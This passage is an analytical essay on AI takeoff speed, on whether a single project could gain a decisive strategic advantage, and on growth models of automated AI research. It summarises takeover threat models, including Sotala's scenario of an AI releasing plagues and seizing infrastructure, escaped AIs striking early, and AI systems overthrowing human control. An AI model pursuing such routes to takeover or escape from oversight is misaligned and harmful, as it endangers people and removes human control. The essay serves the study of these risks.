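The later stages also feed back into the earlier ones. *Lab vs. Life*, a critical summary of the essay, contrasts self-driving cars with AlphaZero, the chess program that surpassed every human player after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's cars have taken about twenty years to develop because they have to learn on real roads, where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much valuable work to resemble driving. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

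People disagree even about how fast AI is spreading now. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the usual evidence for rapid diffusion, which is that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to a tool is different from relying on it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained reasoning models such as o1, less than 1 percent of its users turned to them on a given day. Their original essay cites a study that found 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

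If power comes from using a technology, a developer that is a year ahead in the laboratory may gain little before its rivals catch up, because hospitals, factories and armies cannot adopt the technology that quickly. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding similarly argues that in past technological revolutions, the balance between great powers shifted toward the country that built the institutions to spread a technology through its economy, which was not necessarily the country that pioneered it.

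But a leader that wants to dominate its rivals does not need its whole economy to adopt AI. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that an attacker can cause harm without the slow process of organisational adoption. They make the point about criminals and terrorists, but it applies equally to a state that uses a new model to break into a rival's networks. So slow adoption is better evidence against a sudden economic lead than against a sudden military one, at least for attacks that need only software.

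A developer can also give its own AI programming tasks without waiting for customers or a regulator's approval, and programming is easier to practise in a laboratory than medicine or driving. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that an AI that became superhuman at programming might also acquire general skills that helped it learn other fields with less feedback. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, disputes both slow diffusion and strict speed limits on AI progress. In the project's scenario *AI 2027*, superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a laboratory.

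Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the most important obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI are outside the system, and better technical design cannot remove them. They acknowledge in a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The opposing view is that sufficiently capable AI could solve its own deployment problems, for instance by learning on the job and adapting to each organisation. If so, the history of electricity would be a poor guide to AI deployment, because electric motors could not redesign the factories that used them.

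### How the predictions have fared

Narayanan and Kapoor told the *AI 2027* team that the world in 2027 would look much like it did in 2025. The economic part of that prediction has held up well so far. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they endorse the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that growth in the United States is about average, unemployment is below 5 percent, and employment and wages are rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation.

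Ordinary economic growth is weak evidence about whether takeoff will be fast or slow, because people who expect a sudden takeoff also expect the economy to look normal until shortly before it. Christiano's four-year doubling of economic output has not visibly begun, so the outcome of his test is still unknown. The close competition between developers is better evidence for shared progress. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the most advanced models are at most a few months ahead of what is publicly available.

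Hanson's record is mixed. As he expected, developers have converged on similar designs and borrow heavily from one another. He was also right that AI would have to inherit a great deal of human knowledge, whereas Yudkowsky had thought a small group of programmer-teachers, and later a large pool of electronic data, could supply enough. But Hanson dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, and language models have come much closer by roughly that route than he thought possible. One such model can help with law, medicine and programming, which fits poorly with his view that innovations seldom apply beyond one industry. He was also too pessimistic about timing, putting human-level AI at least a century away in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*.

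Narayanan and Kapoor claimed in 2025 that AI was nowhere near improving itself. This is the claim hardest to reconcile with the events of 2026, since AI now writes most of its developers' code. Some barriers to adoption have also proved easy to remove. Hardly any ChatGPT users had chosen reasoning models for themselves, but many more used them once OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to them automatically.

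## The case that gradual progress can still end in a decisive lead

Christiano expects AI to transform the world gradually, and people who agree with him often conclude that nobody will get far enough ahead to dominate everyone else. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted the premise but disputed the conclusion. He had heard Christiano say that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that even in that future there was at least a 30 percent chance that one project or one AI would become able to take over the world.

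The estimate covers only the ability to take over. A project that controlled its AI might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects, whereas an AI outside human control might take over.

### From thirty years to a few months

Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. For instance, he said the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, meaning roughly that a single iron-hulled steamship could have beaten all of them combined.

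He also imagined sending the whole of Germany in 1939 back to 1910. He estimated its strength using chess's Elo ratings, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 90 percent of the time. He put 1939 Germany about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. By comparison, he put the Axis powers of 1941 about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which gave them about a 15 percent chance of winning. These ratings are guesses by someone who says he is no historian, and they make his claim more precise without adding evidence for it.

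If a 30-year lead would have been enough during the Industrial Revolution, a three-year lead would be enough with progress ten times as fast, and a lead of less than four months with progress 100 times as fast. No country got 30 years ahead. England passed laws to keep its new technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints and expertise. A lead of months or a few years is much easier to keep. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and still needed another four years to build its own.

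Kokotajlo expected the leading AI companies to "go quiet" early in the takeoff, backed by huge investments or government funding. They would still use public research but keep their own discoveries secret. In his example, the leader starts a year ahead, and sales, spying and leaks cut this to six months. At 10 to 100 times the old pace, six months equals 5 to 50 years of progress. His own figure is 15 to 150 years, which would require progress 30 to 300 times as fast. The difference matters because a six-month lead equals 30 years of progress only if the pace is at least 60 times the old one.

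### Whether 1939 Germany would have won

One reader objected that 1939 Germany's tanks would have advanced quickly but soon stopped for lack of fuel. Germany had too little fuel and ammunition in reserve to finish conquering western Europe, and until 1941 it relied on trade with the Soviet Union for supplies that the Russia of 1910 could not have provided.

Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have conquered western Europe before its economy collapsed and then used the industry it captured. The reader answered that European industry in 1910 could not have produced fuel and steel in the quantity or quality needed to keep a 1939 army moving. Kokotajlo conceded that this might be right.

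The time travel causes part of this problem, because a country that pulls ahead in its own time still has its suppliers, at least until it attacks them. But an AI developer would have a similar weakness, because it needs chips, electricity and equipment that other companies make, and a lead in software would not quickly replace them. The thought experiment is therefore better evidence for the claim that a 30-year lead wins battles than for the claim that it lets one country conquer and hold the world.

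### Getting ahead without out-innovating the world

A common objection is that a single project could win a decisive lead only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which each project finds new ideas and decides whether to publish or hoard them. Every project can use all the public ideas and its own hoard. The project with the largest hoard is therefore ahead of every other project, even if it finds only a small share of the world's ideas.

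Suppose the world finds 100 ideas a year. The leader finds 10 and the runner-up finds 9, and both keep theirs secret, while everyone else publishes the other 81. The leader gains 91 ideas a year and the runner-up gains 90. After ten years the leader is ten ideas ahead of the runner-up, even though the rest of the world has found nine times as many ideas as the leader. Kokotajlo added that the gap would grow faster in a real takeoff, because a project with more ideas would also find new ones more quickly.

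Hanson also pointed out that a project that hoards its technology has less to sell. Kokotajlo thought that investors, a parent company or a government could support such a project for about five years. DeepMind, for example, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had never made a profit by 2019 and was losing roughly a billion dollars a year. Christiano replied that projects that sold their technology could spend the income on more research, so a project that refused to sell would fall behind. The faster AI made the economy grow, the sooner this would happen, because a rich backer might within a year be poor compared with the companies selling AI.

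Another reader suggested that a company could sell the use of its technology without revealing how it worked, as Google does with its search engine. Most leading AI companies now charge for access to models whose parameters they keep secret. This protects them only partly, because rivals can train their own models on the answers. Still, a leader can keep its secrets and earn far more than Kokotajlo's scenario of quiet, investor-funded laboratories suggests.

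Followers might also share their ideas and shut the leader out. Kokotajlo doubted they could, because they would have to prevent leaks across a large part of the world. He also thought AI progress depended mostly on a few talented people talking face to face, and so was harder to pool than trade is. Christiano gave more weight to computing power, energy and data, and expected a coalition to look much like the ordinary world economy. Computing power has played a large part in AI progress since 2019, which supports Christiano's view of what a leader would need.

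### The mistake Kokotajlo found

A few months after publishing the argument, Kokotajlo realised that it had a serious flaw. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* first restates an improved version of it. He reasoned that a 30-year lead was probably not enough to conquer everyone else for much of history, but probably has been since the Industrial Revolution. This suggests that the necessary lead shrinks as progress speeds up. Leads of 0.3 to 3 years are fairly common today, so an AI project could well have one when takeoff begins. If it kept that lead for a few years, it would probably gain a decisive advantage.

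Kokotajlo still accepted all of this except his reasons for thinking that a project could keep its lead. He had expected a leading project to lose ground through leaks, spying and lost sales, but also to have sole use of its own discoveries, attract talent and investment, collect more data from its users, and perhaps lobby for rules that held competitors back. The advantages had seemed to outweigh the losses.

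But he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. When everyone innovates ten times as fast, a project must hoard ten times as many ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

In the example with 100 ideas a year, suppose the leader starts three years ahead of the runner-up. The runner-up gains 90 ideas a year, so the lead is 270 ideas. Now suppose both speed up roughly tenfold, so that the leader gains 910 ideas a year and the runner-up gains 900. After three years the gap has grown to 300 ideas, but the runner-up can now find that many in four months. Kokotajlo's standard requires a three-year lead at the new pace, which is 2,700 ideas.

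If each project relies entirely on its own discoveries, a three-year lead would stay at three years, which by Kokotajlo's standard would probably be enough for a decisive lead. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. Public ideas are like a strong wind behind both cars. If the wind provides 90 percent of the acceleration, the distance between the cars grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks greatly.

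A leader therefore has to do much of the world's research itself. Kokotajlo guessed that a company with 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He did not derive this figure from the model.

After the correction, he told a reader that the argument now led to "something close to the opposite conclusion", because leads shrink automatically when many projects contribute to progress. The correction also made him less interested in whether one project could dominate the world and more interested in points of no return, after which people could no longer change course. The scenario he then found most plausible was many powerful AI systems joining together to overthrow human control.

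Christiano agreed that a major country might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but he did not think a company could. Kokotajlo's figure of 30 years is based on countries, and AI projects start out far smaller. Kokotajlo replied that small groups have often gained control of much larger ones, as Hernán Cortés did in Mexico. He imagined a company using AI to take over the US government through lobbying and activism, without fighting it.

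### Whether leaks speed up too

How much of the original argument holds depends partly on leaks. Kokotajlo expected research to speed up far more than spying, because spies would still have to infiltrate organisations run by people.

Suppose a leader finds 10 ideas a year that nobody else has, and each stays secret for three years. It then holds 30 secrets at any time. If research becomes 100 times as fast but secrets still last three years, it holds 3,000, which is more than the 2,700 it needed in the earlier example. If secrets also leak 100 times as fast, it still holds only 30. When everything speeds up equally, a one-year lead at 100 times the pace is as hard to keep as a 100-year lead today.

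Even if leaks stay slow, 3,000 secrets will not help the leader much against a rival that has found nearly as many useful ideas of its own. The calculation also assumes that secrets leak one at a time. Someone who steals a finished model gets the benefit of many ideas at once, and a single theft gives away more when the leader has kept more secrets. The thief may need months to learn to use the stolen software as well as its owners do, though AI might speed up that learning.

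Kokotajlo concluded that slow leaks would help a leader, but he was unsure whether they would offset the automatic shrinking of its lead. He still thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely in an AI takeoff than in earlier periods of rapid growth.

By July 2026 his main concern was a much faster takeoff. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he gave the end of 2028 as his median estimate for when AI research would be fully automated. He expected the balance of power to shift toward the countries with superintelligence, probably just one at first. If companies kept racing in secret, a few of them might be able to destroy their competitors, and they would have a reason to do so before the others caught up.

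His concern about secretive companies fits the corrected argument better than it fit the 2019 scenario. A company that automates its own research and hides the results gets more of its progress from internal work and less from public ideas that also help its rivals. But the conclusion then depends on whether automated research accelerates progress, which the 2019 argument was meant to avoid.

### Sotala's narrower route to a decisive advantage

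Kokotajlo asked how far ahead a project would have to be to gain a decisive advantage. In 2016, Kaj Sotala had asked which abilities an AI would need, and how good it would have to be at them. He wrote *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* for the Foundational Research Institute, a group that studied future risks. He argued that a fast takeoff would be enough for a decisive advantage but was not necessary. An AI could also get one if its ability in a single form of attack exceeded people's ability to defend themselves.

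In his example, an AI is better at biological warfare than people are at stopping it, and moderately good at logistics and manufacturing. It releases deadly plagues, then uses drone factories it bought legally to build its own infrastructure and take over abandoned facilities. This AI may be no better than people at many other things, so arguments about how far intelligence can exceed human level might not settle whether it is dangerous.

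A small advantage in one ability could be enough for a decisive lead if attack is easier than defence. Sotala quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who argues that attackers usually benefit from new technology first, because law and bureaucracy do not slow them down. An attacker also needs to succeed only once against defenders who must stop every attack. But Schneier adds that society mostly wins anyway, because attackers cannot do enough damage to destroy it. Sotala's scenario therefore requires AI to make that much damage possible.

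It also requires the AI to survive its own attack. An AI that depends on power stations run by people would gain nothing by killing those people unless it could replace them. Surviving is much harder than causing destruction, though it will become easier as more of the economy is automated. An AI that expected people to destroy it might attack even if it was unsure it could rebuild.

Sotala notes that how capable an AI must be to take over also depends on what it wants. An AI that cared only about calculating digits of pi could use very destructive methods. One that wanted to make living people happy would need to take over without killing many of them, which might take much more skill.

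An AI might gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, describes three sudden routes to such an advantage: spare hardware, machines that design ever faster machines, and an intelligence explosion. A fourth route is gradual and doesn't require anyone to get ahead of anyone else. Companies and governments hand over more work to AI because it is cheaper and better, until AI runs large parts of society.

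Sotala used these routes to answer critics who said that AI takeover required a long chain of unlikely events. If four independent routes each had a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. These figures are only an illustration, and the real routes are not independent. All of them depend on highly capable AI, and an AI that could not act in the physical world without people might fail on every route.

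### Great harm without world domination

An AI could also do enormous damage without being able to take over. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) introduced the term "major strategic advantage" for an advantage large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society. Sotala counted a risk as catastrophic if it could seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill ten million people or more. An AI that killed that many people and was then destroyed would have had a major strategic advantage but not a decisive one.

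This lower standard changes when an AI might act. An AI with no rivals could wait until it was almost certain to win. But if several AIs were each capable of taking over eventually, waiting would give the others time to act first. Sotala reasons that an AI might therefore attack with only a slim chance of success if it expected its chances to get worse. It might also want only enough independence to protect itself from stronger AIs.

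Competition between AI developers may therefore prevent any one of them from dominating, but it may also make a failed but very destructive attack by AIs more likely. In one of Sotala's scenarios, several escaped AIs, none of them enormously capable, attack early because each fears that another is stronger. People eventually contain them, but only after they do catastrophic damage.

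## Whether automated AI research would keep accelerating

An AI that could do the work of AI researchers would speed up progress at first. Progress would then keep accelerating only if the extra research outweighed the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

### The growth model

Most recent work on this question starts from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Applied to AI, it describes software efficiency, A, or how much an AI system accomplishes with a fixed amount of hardware:

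dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the rate at which efficiency improves. L is the amount of research labor, and δ is a constant for how productive that labor is. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. When it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because some of them do the same work. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. When it is above 0, a fixed number of researchers improves efficiency by a smaller percentage each year.

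Once AI does all the research, labor depends on how much compute, C, the developer gives its AI researchers and on how efficiently they use it, so L = C × A. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the pace of progress as a percentage growth rate:

(1/A) · dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

With compute fixed, the pace rises as A rises if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort. Ord instead uses r for 1 + λ − β, the exponent on A once AI supplies the labor. Both quantities equal 1 when λ = β, but they otherwise differ.

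The table is based on β = 0.5 and an assumed six months for the first doubling of efficiency. Each doubling then multiplies the pace by 2^(λ−β).

| λ | r | Pace after each doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.93 times as fast | 7 years |
| 0.5 | 1 | Unchanged | 5 years |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.19 times as fast | 2 years 7 months |

In the last row, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a little over three years. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects that to happen. They expect the equation to stop being accurate before then, for example as AI approaches physical limits.

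Even if r is below 1, so that progress does not keep accelerating, automation could put a company very far ahead. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's hardware can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on research that takes a person one working day. That is enough for 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needs no more compute to run than today's models. With λ at 0.4, multiplying a company's research labor by only 1,000 would at once make progress about 16 times as fast (1,000^0.4). Progress would then slow by 7 percent each time efficiency doubled, and efficiency would have to double 40 times before the pace fell back to where it began.

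That calculation applies Jones's model far outside the conditions it was built for, which were economies where the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that the model puts no limit on how much research can happen at once, so in the model a large enough workforce would make almost unlimited progress immediately. They doubt that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could do that in five minutes, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time.

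The model also treats better AI as equivalent to more copies of the same AI. Ord remarks that it describes an explosion of labor, not of intelligence, and Ho and Whitfill note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably change little. Greater intelligence might be worth more than greater numbers, though there is little evidence on how much more. If it is, the true returns are higher than the model implies.

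### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three fields of AI. They measured research effort by counting published papers, and compared its growth with earlier estimates of how quickly each field's software had improved. For example, if research effort doubles twice while software efficiency doubles three times, r is 1.5.

Their central estimates ranged from about 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest was for language models. The uncertainty is large, with 90 percent ranges of 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models.

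Chan and colleagues used these results to project how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency multiplies the pace by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. They start from the recent pace, with software improvements doubling training efficiency about every 4.5 months. After about a year and a half, or eight to nine doublings, software progress would be ten times as fast.

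A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but they hope that the ratio of the two exponents, r, is more reliable than either one alone. The projection, however, depends on the difference between them. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, β is 0.72 and the difference shrinks to 0.28. Progress still reaches ten times the pace, but it takes about 23 months instead of 17.

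Software is also only part of AI progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent progress came from better software and half from more compute. On that assumption, if compute stopped growing, software would have to improve twice as fast to keep AI improving at its recent rate. If software improved ten times as fast, AI would improve about five times as fast as it has recently.

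Counting papers is a crude way to measure research. For example, language models rely on residual connections, a technique for passing information past layers of a neural network, but a count of language papers misses that work because it came largely from computer vision. Chan and colleagues add that the estimates come from years when compute was growing fast. Some of the software gains may have been possible only on bigger computers, so r could be lower with fixed hardware. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them could raise r.

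Chess programs offer better data on results because their playing strength gives a continuous record of progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, with a range of about 0.5 to 1.1. So one of the lowest estimates comes from the field with the best record of progress, although chess may be a poor guide to language models.

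### Compute for experiments

Automated AI researchers need hardware to test their ideas as well as to run on. Ho and Whitfill examined this with a second method, based on OpenAI's staff and compute since late 2022. They estimate that software efficiency grew almost as fast as the company's combined research inputs, giving an r of about 0.96. But compute accounts for roughly two thirds of research spending. If its share of spending reflects its contribution, doubling the number of researchers without adding hardware raises research effort by only about 26 percent (2^⅓ ≈ 1.26).

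This cuts r to a third. The estimates from paper counts fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, and the OpenAI estimate falls to about 0.3. None of these is high enough for software progress to keep accelerating without more compute.

That correction still assumes that more labor always helps. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labor can replace compute. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is how far a company shifts from one input to the other when their relative prices change. If it is above 1, AI researchers can make up for scarce hardware, such as by choosing experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, scarce hardware limits research effort no matter how many AI researchers there are. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly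 implausible.

The estimate uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. The resulting elasticity was 2.58, well above the threshold.

But the companies' largest models were growing too, and experiments on small models may reveal little about large ones. When Whitfill and Wu counted the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford, instead of its total research compute, their estimate of the elasticity fell to about zero. In that case, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments, and an explosion driven by software alone is impossible.

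More efficient algorithms do not remove this limit. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also make the next large training run more powerful, so the experiments needed to prepare for it grow proportionally. Learning from small experiments helps more. A company that can extrapolate from runs a thousandth of the full size can do a thousand times as many, but this is a one-time gain. For its research to keep accelerating, its AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

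Neither elasticity is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year. They warn that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed. By contrast, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite figures showing that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research and development compute for experiments in 2024 and 10 percent for final training runs. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way.

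The ratio of researchers to compute has changed by orders of magnitude and progress has continued throughout, which is some evidence against a hard limit. Tom Davidson, discussing his paper *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, found this evidence persuasive against the simplest version of the bottleneck argument, but weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments.

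Even if compute limits how fast software progress can get, that limit might be high. Under one common formula in Davidson's post, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold, but a year's worth of progress would then take about 12 days. A rival counting on the compute bottleneck to keep the leader within reach would therefore need to know how high the limit is.

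Compute may also limit which discoveries are useful. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the algorithms that help large models most also take the most compute to find and validate. Tadepalli cites an analysis by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that accounts for a roughly 7,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold was independent of scale. If future gains are similar, a company with fixed hardware would soon have algorithms too advanced to exploit on its computers.

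Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation: developers found algorithms suited to ever larger computers because they kept buying such computers. If their hardware had been fixed, they might have looked for different algorithms. Hardware also doesn't have to stay fixed, since a company with better AI can earn more and buy more chips. This would loosen the limit, but more slowly than software improves.

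### Data

Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text for training to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Developers have partly replaced this text with problems whose answers a computer can check, such as programming tasks. A model attempts each problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed.

AI research suits this method better than biology does, because its experiments are quicker and their results clearer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think progress is more likely, in the near term, to accelerate only in some fields. AI could rapidly get better at improving algorithms, and at similar work in mathematics and programming, while improving slowly elsewhere, because the feedback loop does not require AI to be good at fields such as medicine or management.

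A company in that position might pull far ahead in software while staying close to its rivals in most other technology. But the two kinds of progress may not stay separate. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a narrow system that discovers, while trying to raise its test scores, how to learn from very few examples and keep learning during use. This discovery could quickly make it better at everything else.

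### Tasks that resist automation

The usual estimates of r assume that AI does all the research. If people still have to do 1 percent of the work on every project, the staff can spend all their time on that 1 percent and support 100 times as much research as before, but no more, however many AI researchers the company adds. If people have to do 10 percent, the limit is ten times. The limits are higher if extra AI work can partly make up for missing human work.

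Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. A simple model by Thomas Kwa predicts 99 percent automation around 2032, according to a summary in *Notes* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

AI may also speed up some parts of model development much more than others. If two processes each use half of the compute in a training run, making one of them 100 times as efficient cuts the total only from 100 units to 50.5. Some improvements also have a natural maximum. Code that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect these differences to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI learns to improve the parts that are limiting progress.

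Tadepalli's model accounts for unautomated work by separating two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the company gets more AI labor for some tasks while people remain the bottleneck on the rest, and if only capability improves, the same AI workforce is spread over more tasks. Progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough, because extra improvement in one cannot make up for too little in the other.

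Tadepalli compares growth in AI efficiency with growth in research staff at leading laboratories. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold. As continuous rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, and their ratio is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's "time horizon", the length of tasks that a model completes with 50 percent success, measured by how long they take a skilled person. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do, judging by the mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests. After removing the part of this growth that came from more compute, Tadepalli gets a return of 3.45, far above the threshold. The result depends on METR's 96 tasks having roughly the same mix of lengths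 as the tasks in real AI research.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of them. In another 37 percent, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. The 49 percent depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose for the inputs, so it is not a probability. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 percent of the simulations, which is a more robust result. So a company could automate research tasks quickly and still not set off an explosion, because its AI researchers were too expensive to run in sufficient numbers.

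The model leaves out compute for experiments, which may make an explosion look easier than it is. It also leaves out full automation and gives no special weight to AI with better research judgement than any person. Including these two factors might make an explosion look more likely.

### How long each cycle takes

The growth equation assumes that every improvement immediately makes the AI a better researcher. In practice, a new model may need three months or more of training before it can help. Ord examined what happens when progress comes in separate cycles, each of which must finish before the next can benefit from it.

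If the first cycle takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of cycles fits into two years, and growth heads toward infinity. But if no cycle can take less than a month, the first four take 22.5 months and the rest take a month each. If each cycle doubles efficiency, growth settles at 12 doublings a year, or about 4,000-fold. Progress then stops accelerating, though it is still faster than any the follower has experienced.

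Ord's requirement that cycle length shrink toward zero applies no matter how much each cycle achieves. Even if cycles have a minimum length, growth can be faster than exponential as long as each cycle brings a larger percentage gain than the last. Ord expects this kind of growth to be more common than the economists' equation implies.

He thinks cycles are highly unlikely to become arbitrarily short. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but this affects only a small part of what makes the model a good researcher. Better training takes months, and a new way of making chips can take decades. In one sequence he finds plausible, progress first grows steadily at the speed of human research. It then accelerates as AI shortens the cycle, continues at a much faster but steady rate, and levels off as improvements run out.

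Cycles could still become much shorter. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* observes that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting quicker. Developers can also repeatedly improve an existing model instead of training a new one, although Chan and colleagues are unsure how far this can go.

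A minimum cycle length also limits how many generations ahead a leader can get. If each generation takes at least three months, a rival three months behind is at most one generation behind. Whether the rival can still defend itself depends on how much capability one generation adds.

### Measurements that would settle the question

Measurements made early in an intelligence explosion cannot show how it will end. Ord describes an AI whose capability grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. Its progress is accelerating, but this pattern could continue indefinitely without capability ever becoming infinite. Measurements can show whether progress is currently speeding up by itself and which possible limit is closest.

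Cunningham and colleagues reduce the first of these questions to a single threshold. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their rough calculation, the acceleration of AI progress would sustain itself if each one-point increase in the index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Companies' own reports imply a gain of about 9 percent per point so far. That is probably an overestimate, but the gain appears to be rising. In a note with the same title, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) describe this link between better AI and faster research as the most uncertain part of the model. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

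A company could measure the link directly by randomly giving some research teams a new model and others the previous one, then comparing how much they achieve. To test the compute bottleneck, Ho and Whitfill propose a similar trial, randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets to see how this affects the software improvements they find. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers helped almost as much as doubling both, compute would not limit progress much. If it barely helped, software alone would be unlikely to cause an explosion.

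Tadepalli's simulations suggest first finding out how fast efficiency is improving. Knowing this would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24 percent. Progress kept accelerating in 85 percent of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth, and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten, partly because companies have revealed little since 2024 about the compute used for their models.

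Companies could also report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Almost nothing is public about how much they spend on running AI researchers. Ord wants companies to report how long each cycle takes, especially the training. Ho and Whitfill want experiments that separate the effects of better data and better algorithms, because they would consider an explosion less likely if most past progress came from data. One reader of their article doubted that new experiments would add much to existing research, and suggested studying whether AI is overcoming specific obstacles, such as its need for so many examples.

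Outside researchers cannot run some of the most useful tests. Testing whether a discovery made on small models still works at the frontier requires a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford. Chan and colleagues want governments to require standard reports from those companies, because current rules either do not adequately cover companies' use of AI in their own research or do not specify what companies must measure.

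## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Anthropic gave METR some of the internal data that outsiders usually lack. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff reviewed the company's benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clearly specified goals.

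### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's main estimate comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

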